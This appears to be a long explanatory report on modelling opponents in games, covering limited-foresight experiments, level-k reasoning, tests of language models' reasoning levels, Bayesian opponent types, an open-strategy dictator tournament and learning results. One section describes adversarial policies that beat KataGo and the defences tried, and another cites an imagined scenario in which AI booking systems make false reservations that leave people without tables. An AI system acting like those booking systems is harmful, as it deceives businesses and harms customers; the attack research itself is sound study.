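In the first experiment, 74 people practised the nine-item game among themselves for 12 rounds, and the share who asked to go first fell from 78% to 3%. Then 80 newcomers joined them for eight rounds of mixed pairs, and all players learned whether their opponent was experienced. The experienced players asked to go first significantly more often against newcomers. Going first was worthwhile in the first two mixed rounds, with an average of 216 points compared with 194 for going second, but it stopped being worthwhile because the newcomers soon improved. Generosity cannot explain the choice, because the experienced players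 who went first won all 15 games in which their opponent made a mistake that allowed them to win.

The mistakes also fit the theory. In the first four practice rounds, about 35% of moves from eight or seven items were mistakes, compared with 21% from six and at most about 2% from four or fewer.

In the second experiment, as in real life, the trained players were not told how experienced their opponent was. The 48 trained players and 54 newcomers used a box of 13 items, and before each game everyone played a similar game against a computer program that played perfectly. The trained players saw only their opponent's result against the program, and they asked to go first more often if the opponent had lost.

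Rampal estimated that 12% of the players in this experiment were short-sighted, 38% middling and 50% far-sighted. To beat the program, a short-sighted player has to ask to go second and then guess right twice, which happens one time in 18. A middling player wins half the time and a far-sighted player always wins. By Bayes' rule, an opponent's loss to the program raises the probability that they are short-sighted from 0.12 to about 0.37, and a win lowers it to about 0.01. Going first against an opponent is the better choice when this probability is above 0.375, so a far-sighted player who has seen the opponent lose once is almost indifferent between going first and going second.

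### Beliefs about what others believe

With three players, what one player thinks another believes about the third can also matter. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018) gives an example in which Ann can stop the game or pass the move to Bob. Bob can stop or pass to Charles, who chooses between outcomes *d* and *e*. Ann's first choice is *d*, and her second is to stop at once. Bob's first choice is *e*, his second is to stop, and his third is *d*.

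Ann believes Charles will notice only *d*. She also believes that Bob thinks Charles will notice only *e*. She therefore expects Bob to pass, hoping Charles will choose *e*, and Charles to choose *d* instead, so she passes. If she thought Bob shared her view of Charles, she would expect Bob to stop, and she would do better to stop first.

Turrini represents such beliefs as chains. One chain describes what Ann believes Charles can see and how she believes he values it, and a longer one describes what Ann believes Bob believes about Charles. To value a position at the edge of their sight, players sample random continuations to the end of the game and average the payoffs. The solution starts with the longest chains and works back, so that each predicted move is a best response to the moves predicted further down. The next player to move then repeats the calculation with their own sight and beliefs.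 Turrini proves that every such game has a solution, and that it matches backward induction if all players see the whole game and believe that the others do too.

The computing time grows at most in proportion to (*n* log *n*)², where *n* is the number of positions in the game tree, counting each sequence of moves separately. That is modest for so many layers of belief, but *n* grows very fast with the number of moves. Ten moves with 30 options each lead to about 590 trillion final positions.

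Two features limit the model's use for prediction. First, each link in a chain is a single definite belief, so Ann cannot assign a 70% probability to Charles missing *e*. Second, players cannot believe that someone else sees a part of the game that they themselves do not see, so Ann can account for other people's blind spots but not her own. In games with unawareness, too, players can only attribute to others a picture of the game no richer than their own.

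### Levels of reasoning

Foresight is how many moves ahead a player looks. Players can also differ in how many levels deep they reason about what others expect them to do, even in a game where each player moves only once. The standard example is the "two thirds of the average" game, in which everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins.

In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not think about the others and guesses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. As the level rises, the guesses approach 0, the only Nash equilibrium. In cognitive hierarchy models, each player instead believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent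 Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the common version in which the share of players at level *k* is e^(−*λ*)*λ*^*k*/*k*!, where *λ* is the average level. The table uses *λ* = 1 as an illustration.

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 0.37 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
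| 3 | 0.06 | 14.8 | 25.9 |

The average guess in this hierarchy is about 38. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) notes that first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37. The best reply to an average of 37 is about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would guess far too low.

Both models depend heavily on what level-0 players are assumed to do. If level-0 players guessed 75 on average instead of 50, a guess of 33 would indicate level 2 instead of level 1. In the contract example, it is even less clear what a B that did not think about A would do. If it kept to the spirit of the deal, a level-1 A would sign. If it picked Fair, Tough or Loophole at random, signing would be worth −2 on average and Guard about 4.3, so a level-1 A would pay for the safeguards.

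The models also build in a kind of overconfidence. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is less sophisticated, and cannot represent an opponent at level 2 or 3. If A signs because it expects a simple, honest B, a B one level above A will predict the signature and try to profit from it. Moving A up two levels would solve that problem but leave A open to a still more sophisticated B.

Level-k models also fail to explain when players make mistakes in the box game. Removing three items when seven are left is a mistake whatever the opponent does next, so no belief about the opponent can justify it. In a level-k model, only level-0 players make such mistakes. Because they choose at random, they should keep making them near the end of the game, but real players almost never make them at that stage.

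Rampal compared the models by log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model makes the observed choices more probable. In the second experiment, the limited-foresight model scored −944, level-k −1,112 and a quantal response model −1,489. In the first, the corresponding scores were −924, −947 and −949, and the limited-foresight model's lead over quantal response was not significant at the 5% level. The limited-foresight model was Rampal's own, and its types were chosen for this game, so the comparison is stronger evidence against level-k in games of this kind than in one-move games like the guessing game.

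### The gain from one more level

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tests whether each further level of reasoning about an opponent helps, using simulated agents in four games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The simplest agent predicts its opponent's next move from past moves. A first-order agent also imagines the opponent making such predictions, a second-order agent imagines a first-order opponent, and so on.

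Suppose you have just played paper in rock-paper-scissors. The simplest opponent expects paper again and plays scissors. If you are a first-order agent, you foresee this and play rock. A second-order opponent foresees the rock and plays paper. Each agent also tracks which order has predicted best so far and can fall back on a simpler one.

The simulations paired each agent with an opponent one order below it. Matches lasted 20 rounds in rock-paper-scissors and its variants, and 50 in a bidding game. First-order and second-order agents clearly won. Third-order agents won only by a small margin, and fourth-order agents gained little or nothing. Against a third-order opponent, the result in rock-paper-scissors depended mostly on which agent learned faster.

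The same pattern appeared in a variant with five moves instead of three, so the small number of moves was not the cause. de Weerd and colleagues trace the pattern to the second-order opponent. Once the third-order agent plays at the second order, none of the opponent's predictions work, so the opponent loses confidence in them and drops back to simple play. When the third-order agent adjusts, the predictions start working again and the opponent goes back to using them. This switching makes the opponent hard to model at any depth. The benefit of modelling the opponent also shrank in a variant where two moves beat each move, because a player indifferent between two good replies is harder to predict.

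These results suggest that an agent should try to find the opponent's level instead of raising its own. The framework of Zhu and colleagues is designed for this. The agent starts with a rough estimate of the average level *λ*, a Gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a*/*b*. After *m* rounds in which the opponent played at levels *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, the mean becomes (*a* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₘ)/(*b* + *m*). With *a* = *b* = 2, seeing levels 2, 2 and 3 raises the mean from 1 to 1.8.

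The agent then has to choose a plan without knowing the opponent's level. An exact solution would allow for everything the agent might learn later, and no algorithm can find one in every case. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an approximation. For each possible level, the agent works out how good each action would be if it knew the opponent was at that level. It then averages the results, weighting each level by its current probability. This keeps the problem manageable, but it ignores the value of what an action might reveal about the opponent's level, so the agent will never test an opponent just to learn its level. Zhu and colleagues report no experiments. They also assume that the agent can infer the opponent's level from its play, which recent tests of language models suggest is the hard part.

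### The reasoning levels of language models

In many games, a player's move doesn't identify their level. Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. Whatever a level-0 player claims, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same as the level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games in which every level up to at least 9 leads to a different move. In one, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

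When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54% of trials but was within one level at least 91% of the time, because it tended to stop one step short. People in similar experiments reach about four levels at most.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least noisy samples, accuracy ranged from 80–91% in the game just described to under 3% in a bargaining game. All four models were more accurate in trials where they wrote out what the opponent expected them to do, though this may be partly because those trials were easier.

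Other tests measure the level a model chooses for itself. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the two-thirds game. Of these, 21 changed their guesses depending on the opponents, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. This shows only that the models expect deeper reasoning from AI than from people, though Kim interprets it as self-awareness. Their guess against humans is lower than the best guess against an average of 37, which is about 25. The game is also so well known that the models may be recalling its standard analysis.

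Teo studied older Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared pot and each does best by giving nothing. People typically give less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, even in a final round announced in advance. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level for each type of game instead of reasoning backwards from the end. That may be true only of small or older models, since Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which models stopped cooperating in the last round.

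## Listing candidate strategies, and what happens when an opponent plays another

An agent may know what an opponent wants and how far ahead it looks without knowing what rule the opponent uses to choose its moves. AI researchers often handle this by listing several complete strategies that the opponent might be using. They call each strategy a type, and the list is the agent's candidate pool.

### Types, a prior and an update

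A type gives the probability of each move the opponent could make, given everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns a prior probability to every type and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the opponent's moves. It then chooses the best response to the mixture of types, which may differ from the best response to the most likely type.

Suppose A now buys parts from B every month and can pay each bill promptly or late. A thinks B is one of three types.

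| Type | Prior | Chance of a good delivery after prompt payment | Chance after late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reciprocal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Careless | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Last month A paid late, and this month's delivery is bad. The probability of a bad delivery after a late payment was 0.1 for Steady, 0.7 for Reciprocal and 0.5 for Careless. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.05, 0.21 and 0.10, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each by 0.36 gives new probabilities of 0.14 for Steady, 0.58 for Reciprocal and 0.28 for Careless.

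Prompt payment helps only if B is Reciprocal, in which case it raises the chance of a good delivery next month by 0.6. If a good delivery is worth 4 more to A than a bad one, prompt payment was worth 0.72 (0.3 × 0.6 × 4) before the update and is worth 1.4 after it. If paying late saves A 1, A was right to pay late last month but should now pay promptly.

The method cannot distinguish between types while they behave the same way. Suppose A adds a type called Patient, which behaves exactly like Steady until A places an unusually large order, and then keeps the money. If A initially thinks Steady is ten times as likely as Patient, it will still think so when it comes to place the large order, however many good deliveries it has seen. A would need other evidence, such as what happened to customers who had already placed large orders.

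B may also follow a rule that is missing from the list. Suppose B shares a lorry with another customer, so that its good and bad deliveries alternate. A pays promptly for the next ten months and sees five good deliveries and five bad ones. A's probability that B is Careless rises from 0.28 to about 0.98, but only because the other types on the list fit the observed average much worse. A now gives every delivery a 50% chance of being good. If it had thought of alternation, it could have predicted each delivery and placed its larger orders in the good months.

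### Where the list comes from

The simplest way to list candidate strategies is by hand, as in A's table of Fair and Tough. Whoever writes the list knows what each type means and why somebody might behave that way, but can include only strategies they have thought of.

Researchers can also generate types by training agents against each other. In the policy-space response oracle method, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, a program starts with a few strategies and finds a suitable mixture of them. It then trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to the list, and repeats the process. This can produce strategies that no programmer would have written down, but it is limited to those the training procedure tends to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related method called MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and the environment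 together to give a learning agent difficult practice.

A newer option is to use a language model, which can generate strategies from a description of the game or possible explanations from the record of play. The agent then scores these like any other types. This is quick, and the suggestions are in plain language, but because they all come from one source, ten suggestions may be variations on two or three familiar ideas.

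### Nine strategies that everyone can read

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game in which every candidate strategy is a plain-language document. In the ordinary dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In Glass's version, every player submits a written strategy that all the others can read. The dictator either shares 60 equally or takes it all, and the choice may depend on the recipient's document. A language model referee reads both documents, applies the dictator's strategy and announces the decision.

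Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so 60 is worth 4.11 and 30 is worth 3.43. The dictator therefore loses 0.68 by sharing, and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. A strategy still gains if it has to share with five more opponents to get one more to share with it.

The main tournament had nine strategies. Each met all nine, including a copy of itself, once as dictator and once as recipient.

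| Strategy | Rule | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from the selfish, and from anyone who shares with the selfish | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
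| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share with those whose choices depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Six of the nine strategies are weakly dominated, as Generous is by Mirror. The three undominated strategies, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, took the top three places.

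Coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, yet they take from each other because Coalition punishes Generous for subsidising Selfish, and Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous. Coalition gives five fewer shares than Mirror, but it loses first place to Mirror by 0.05 because Chivalry withholds one share from it. If Chivalry had not entered, Coalition would have won by 2.7.

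Claude Opus 4.6 was the referee for these results. Glass then gave the same 81 decisions to two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original referee on 97.5% of them and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%. Every decision in the results had the support of at least two of the three models. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter counts as subsidising the selfish.

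Agreement of this kind shows that the results do not depend much on which model is the referee, but the models may share a bias. When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would. Both sharing and both taking fit that rule equally well, and more reasoning about what the other would do cannot settle which happens. The referee chose sharing. Glass defends this as what the author of such a document probably intended, since the best-known reciprocal strategies start by cooperating. That reading is reasonable, but part of Mirror's score depends on it.

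### A belief that reproduces itself

An entrant to the tournament does not know which strategies the others will submit. Glass assumes that the other entrants are exchangeable, so a single probability distribution over the pool can represent them. But they are also trying to choose strategies that will do well against the field. Glass therefore looks for a belief that matches the distribution of the entrants' choices when they all hold that belief and choose by the quantal response formula.

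To find one, Glass starts with some distribution, calculates each strategy's expected payoff against it, and uses the formula to turn these payoffs into a new distribution. Glass repeats this until the distribution stops changing. Glass takes *β* to reflect hidden differences between authors, not their mistakes.

If all nine strategies start out equally likely, Coalition has an expected payoff of 6.56 per opponent and Chivalry 6.41. At *β* = 20, the 0.15 difference makes Coalition about 20 times as likely as Chivalry after one step, since exp(20 × 0.15) ≈ 20. Chivalry almost disappears before its punishment of Coalition can have much effect. If Chivalry starts with a large enough lead, Coalition disappears instead. Glass tried 2,000 starting beliefs, drawn evenly from all possible distributions over the pool, and found two stable outcomes.

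| | Enforcement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of starting beliefs that lead there** | 80% | 20% |
| Mirror | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Cooperation coalition | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.33 | about 0 |
| Chivalry | about 0 | 0.19 |
| Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous | about 0 | 0.17 each |

The protection outcome requires Chivalry's initial probability to exceed roughly 0.10 plus 1.3 times Coalition's. In both outcomes nearly everyone shares with everyone they are likely to meet, so total welfare differs by only 0.3%. The outcome still matters to an author deciding whether to submit Generous, because Generous survives only under protection.

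The 80% figure is the share of all possible starting beliefs, counted evenly, that lead to enforcement. The probability that real authors would end up there may be different, because their first guesses need not be spread evenly. Nearly all of them may have read the same few books about cooperation. The outcome also depends on the stakes and on what authors want. Enforcement is the only stable outcome if there is less than about 26 to divide, or if about 11% of the authors care about total welfare instead of their own payoff.

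With this calculation, an agent trying to predict others guesses where their reasoning starts instead of guessing what they will do. This helps when most plausible starting points lead to the same outcome, as they do here. But near the boundary between the two regions, a small change in the starting belief can reverse the prediction.

### One more strategy can change the ranking

Glass points out that no strategy is even weakly dominant over the space of all possible strategies. For any strategy, someone can write another that recognises it and treats it differently from all others. Conclusions about which strategies are good therefore hold only for a particular pool of strategies and a particular prior over that pool.

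Adding a tenth strategy, Patron, to the scores above shows this. Patron shares with strategies that always share and takes from all others. Generous and Patron share with each other, so Generous scores 6.87 against Patron. Every other strategy scores at most 4.11 against Patron, because Patron gives it nothing. Four strategies used to dominate Generous, but now none does. With four Patrons in the pool, Generous would narrowly overtake Mirror and lead the table. Adding a strategy that shared only with Selfish would likewise leave Selfish undominated.

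Calling Four Patrons far-fetched is a judgement about the prior. An author who gives nonzero probability to every strategy in a pool will never choose a weakly dominated one, because the strategy that dominates it does better against at least one strategy in the pool and worse against none. This argument doesn't need exact probabilities, but it does need the complete pool, which an agent worried about strategies it has not conceived of does not have.

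The nine documents contain only about five hundred words. They come from a pool of strategies that entrants submitted or AI models suggested, and Glass is the study's only author. The tournament's rules also exclude secret handshakes, in which strategies recognise each other by a password and cooperate only among themselves. Real opponents would have good reason to use them. The finding that conditional cooperation does well may hold in a much larger pool, but the narrow margin between Mirror and Coalition probably would not.

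### Language models that read and play

Predicting other agents can be hard even when their strategies are readable. In an open Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in 2013, the programs received each other's source code. Analysing an unfamiliar program was so unreliable that, as Glass recounts, the top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played randomly.

Language models can do better, because they can describe in words what an unfamiliar program is meant to do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested them as players in such open-source games, where the models submitted their own programs and analysed those of others. Glass leaves out the program, on the grounds that the approach works because of the model's description of the strategy.

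Most opponents do not publish their strategies. CoopEval, a benchmark that Tewolde and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests language-model agents in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares four ways to encourage cooperation: repeated play, reputation, mediation by a third party and binding contracts. In one-off games, models that were better at reasoning defected more readily.

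Glass suggests that these models might cooperate conditionally if they could read the opponent's strategy, which would mean they defected partly because they could not see it. This is not established, because Glass proposes the experiment but has not run it. Zhang and Sarkar's results lend it some support, since their models did much better when the prompt described the opponent. Still, a published strategy is informative only if its author follows it. Glass's referee ensures this, but B could show A a document stating good intentions and then invoke clause 14.

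### A weak strategy that beats a champion

The game of Go provides a well-documented case of an opponent outside the list. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. When it searches ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own neural network, so its list in effect contains one type of opponent, another KataGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit this. Their adversary could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position, and its search used the network's highest-rated moves to predict KataGo's replies. Its pool therefore also contained only one type, but the correct one. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo.

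The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

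Repeating the training against the protected program produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it all. This attack also worked against the unprotected program, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

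With 4,096 steps KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on good home equipment. (The last two rates come from only 50 games each.)

The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Anyone who ranked players by strength would have put it near the bottom and predicted an easy win for KataGo. The same reasoning was sound when the chess onlooker used it to predict Kasparov's win. It fails here because KataGo had earned its record against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

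KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning. For most of a losing game, it typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and that estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. An agent that doubts its list only after a surprise may therefore do so too late, because a good attack looks like ordinary bad play until it succeeds.

People can use the attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without any help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

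### Defending against attacks already seen

These win rates are out of date, because KataGo's developers soon responded. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The old adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 search steps.

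Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own practice on handmade positions, which had grown. The second was nine rounds in which the defender trained against the latest attack and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The third was a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the usual convolutional networks had trouble with large rings because they build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table compares known attacks with newly trained ones.

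| Defence | Result against known attacks | Win rate of a newly trained attack at 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on handmade positions | No losses to the original ring attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent of games lost | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% of games lost to the original attack, at 512 steps | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. The 42% attack needed about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender. Another attack, which needed less than 5%, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Computing power also limits the defender, because finding the attacks in the nine-round arms race took 18 times as much of it as learning to stop them. A list of known attacks therefore grows slowly.

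Most of the new attacks were still ring attacks, with differences in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The only really new attack was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, which the rule against repeating a position forbids. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, at 512 search steps.

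The KataGo project released its first version with transformer networks in July 2026 and uploaded the first of them to its main training run in August. Its strongest network is now a transformer. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current networks. But their own transformer lost to the ring attack, so the new design may not be enough by itself to prevent such attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* found that a network mixing transformer and convolutional blocks resists the ring adversary better than a purely convolutional one. This is encouraging, but earlier defences also did well against attacks that already existed.

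Some professionals believe the weakness remains. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even when they give the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark in August. Ke was describing a method that others had found, and he did not say which versions it beats, so his remark is weak evidence about the newest networks.

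### Opponents who respond to the agent itself

The Go adversaries attacked a program that stayed fixed while they trained, but outside such experiments both sides usually keep changing. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this produces behaviour that no past data contain. An AI system learns from a record of how people, organisations and other systems behaved before its release. After the release, they notice what it does and adjust. Because they are responding to this particular system, no record completed before it existed can include their adjustments, however large the record is.

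They also argue that exploiting a pattern tends to destroy it, because it gives the people who lose out more reason to change their behaviour. In their imagined example, set in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI booking systems learn to reserve tables that nobody has asked for, so that their own users can always get one. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems treat the false bookings as real demand. As a result, fully booked restaurants are half empty, and hundreds of people cannot get a table. Each system does what its designers asked, but the patterns it uses stop being accurate once all the systems act on them.

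The argument is strongest for the first system of its kind, because later ones can learn from how people responded to their predecessors. Trivedi and colleagues themselves mention that financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to automated trading, and a developer of a new trading system could use that history. A did something similar when it counted how many generations of negotiating software had brought a new trick. Responses can also be helpful. If B learns that A always pays promptly, B may offer better terms, which strengthens the pattern A relied on.

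Trivedi and colleagues concede part of this, describing the adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". People change their habits, organisations change their rules, and other AI systems are retrained. An agent can list these kinds of change in advance and ask who would gain from each, much as A used B's goals to limit how much it could lose to an unknown strategy.

The Go experiments suggest that predicting the kind of attack helps an agent only if it can recognise new examples of it. After a few rounds of the arms race, anyone could have predicted that the next attack would involve a ring. Yet the defender, which had trained against nine versions of the attack, still lost 42% of its games to the tenth, even with deep search. It had learned to stop particular rings without learning what was dangerous about rings in general. For A, listing "any clause that releases the money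 before delivery" would cover many tricks it has never seen, while listing "clause 14" would stop only one.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest that the program could defend itself by continuing to update while others are still learning to exploit it. Each new attack would then have less time to work, and the defence would not depend on preparing for every attack beforehand.

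## Learning an opponent's strategy from play

An opponent that adapts can still be following a single strategy, because a strategy is a complete plan that may include how to learn. If B starts with particular beliefs, updates them by a fixed rule and acts on them in a fixed way, those beliefs and rules determine B's move after every possible history of play. A could include this plan in its list of possible strategies and learn by Bayes' rule that B is following it. But B's plan depends on what B expects of A, which is also learning.

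### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave a condition under which Bayesian learners come to predict each other. The players repeat the same game forever, see every move, and give later payoffs less weight than earlier ones. Each player knows its own payoffs but need not know the others'. It has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to its beliefs. The condition is that every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. If this holds, the players predict future play accurately in the long run, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

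In one example, A and B play the Stag Hunt from the beginning of the report once a day. A considers two strategies for B. Under Loyal, B hunts stag with probability 0.9 as long as A has always hunted stag. Under Erratic, B hunts stag with probability 0.5 whatever A does. B is Loyal, but A gives this a probability of only 0.01. A therefore predicts that B will hunt stag with probability 0.504. This is just above 0.5, the threshold above which stag is the better choice, so A hunts stag.

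The odds of Loyal against Erratic rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each time B hunts stag, and fall by a factor of 5 each time B hunts hare. If B hunts stag on 27 of the first 30 days, the odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to about 630 to 1, and A gives a probability of 0.899 that B will hunt stag the next day.

The same thing happens with longer lists. If B's real strategy makes up 0.01 of A's prior, the prior gives any history of play at least 0.01 times the probability that the real strategy gives it. If A's forecasts stayed wrong, the real strategy would keep predicting better than A, and the ratio of its probability to A's would tend to grow without limit. But that ratio can never exceed 100, so A's forecasts must approach the truth. This holds even if the real strategy's share of the prior is very small. With a share of 0.01, A's total expected loss from wrong forecasts, measured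 in natural logarithms, is at most ln 100, or 4.6, and a share a thousand times smaller would raise this limit only to 11.5.

A learns only what B does in situations that actually arise. Since A never hunts hare, it never finds out whether B would punish this for a day or for ever. The players' strategies may therefore not form a Nash equilibrium even when their play looks like one. We can construct the equilibrium that their play resembles by keeping each player's actual moves and replacing its untested reactions with the ones the other player expects. Each player then responds well to the other's revised strategy, and play stays the same. Schipper's self-confirming equilibrium also allows players to be wrong about reactions they never test.

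### Why the condition is hard to meet

Some small classes of strategies do satisfy the condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses one that Kalai and Lehrer used for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. The one exception has no set round and never defects first. If A thinks B will probably start defecting in round 11, A's best response is to start in round 10, and that strategy is also in the class. Whatever weights the players give to the strategies, their best responses are in the class too.

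Most natural priors do not have this property. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, and initially considers all biases equally likely. After ten rounds in which both have shown heads six times, each gives the other a probability of 7/12 of showing heads next. A therefore shows heads for certain and B shows tails for certain. Both players are making definite choices based on the record. Neither player's prior includes an opponent that does this, so neither prior has a grain of truth.

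A could add B's actual rule to its list, and B could add A's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not end the problem. A longer list changes B's forecasts, and so its best response. The new best response may be missing from A's list, and when A adds it, A's own best response changes too. A best response also tends to be more complicated than the strategies on the list, because following it requires working out what each of them would do and weighting them by how well they fit the record. Listing every possible strategy would not work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

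### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved, in papers of 1997 and 2005, that a class cannot have this property together with some others that seem reasonable. His result covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no move weakly dominates the others and a player that has to commit to a definite move can guarantee itself less than it could get by replying to the opponent's mix of moves. In matching pennies these amounts are 0 and ½. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise it, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

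- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also has a deterministic one whose moves the randomising strategy always makes with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has an approximate best response in the class.

Suppose A's best response is a deterministic strategy in the class. By swapping heads and tails, B can obtain a strategy that shows the opposite side to A's after every history, so that A loses every round. But A is supposed to learn to predict every strategy in the class, including this one, and a player who could predict B's moves would start winning. A's strategy is therefore not a best response. The condition on randomising strategies extends the argument to them. Dropping the swapped strategies from the prior would avoid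 the contradiction, but it is hard to defend a prior that allows for a pattern and rules out the same pattern with heads and tails exchanged.

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012; the result first appeared in 2001) puts no restrictions on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. It assumes that a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, is added to every payoff before play begins. The players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.

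In their example, A and B play matching pennies for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B heads, a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose for now that the players care only about the current round. B will toss a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to B. B's tastes determine the single forecast of A's behaviour at which this happens, perhaps a probability of 0.5137... with endless further digits. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so B's forecast can take at most about a million values. The chance that one of them is exactly the forecast that makes B indifferent is zero, and the same is true in every other round. So in each round B chooses one side for certain, and so does A.

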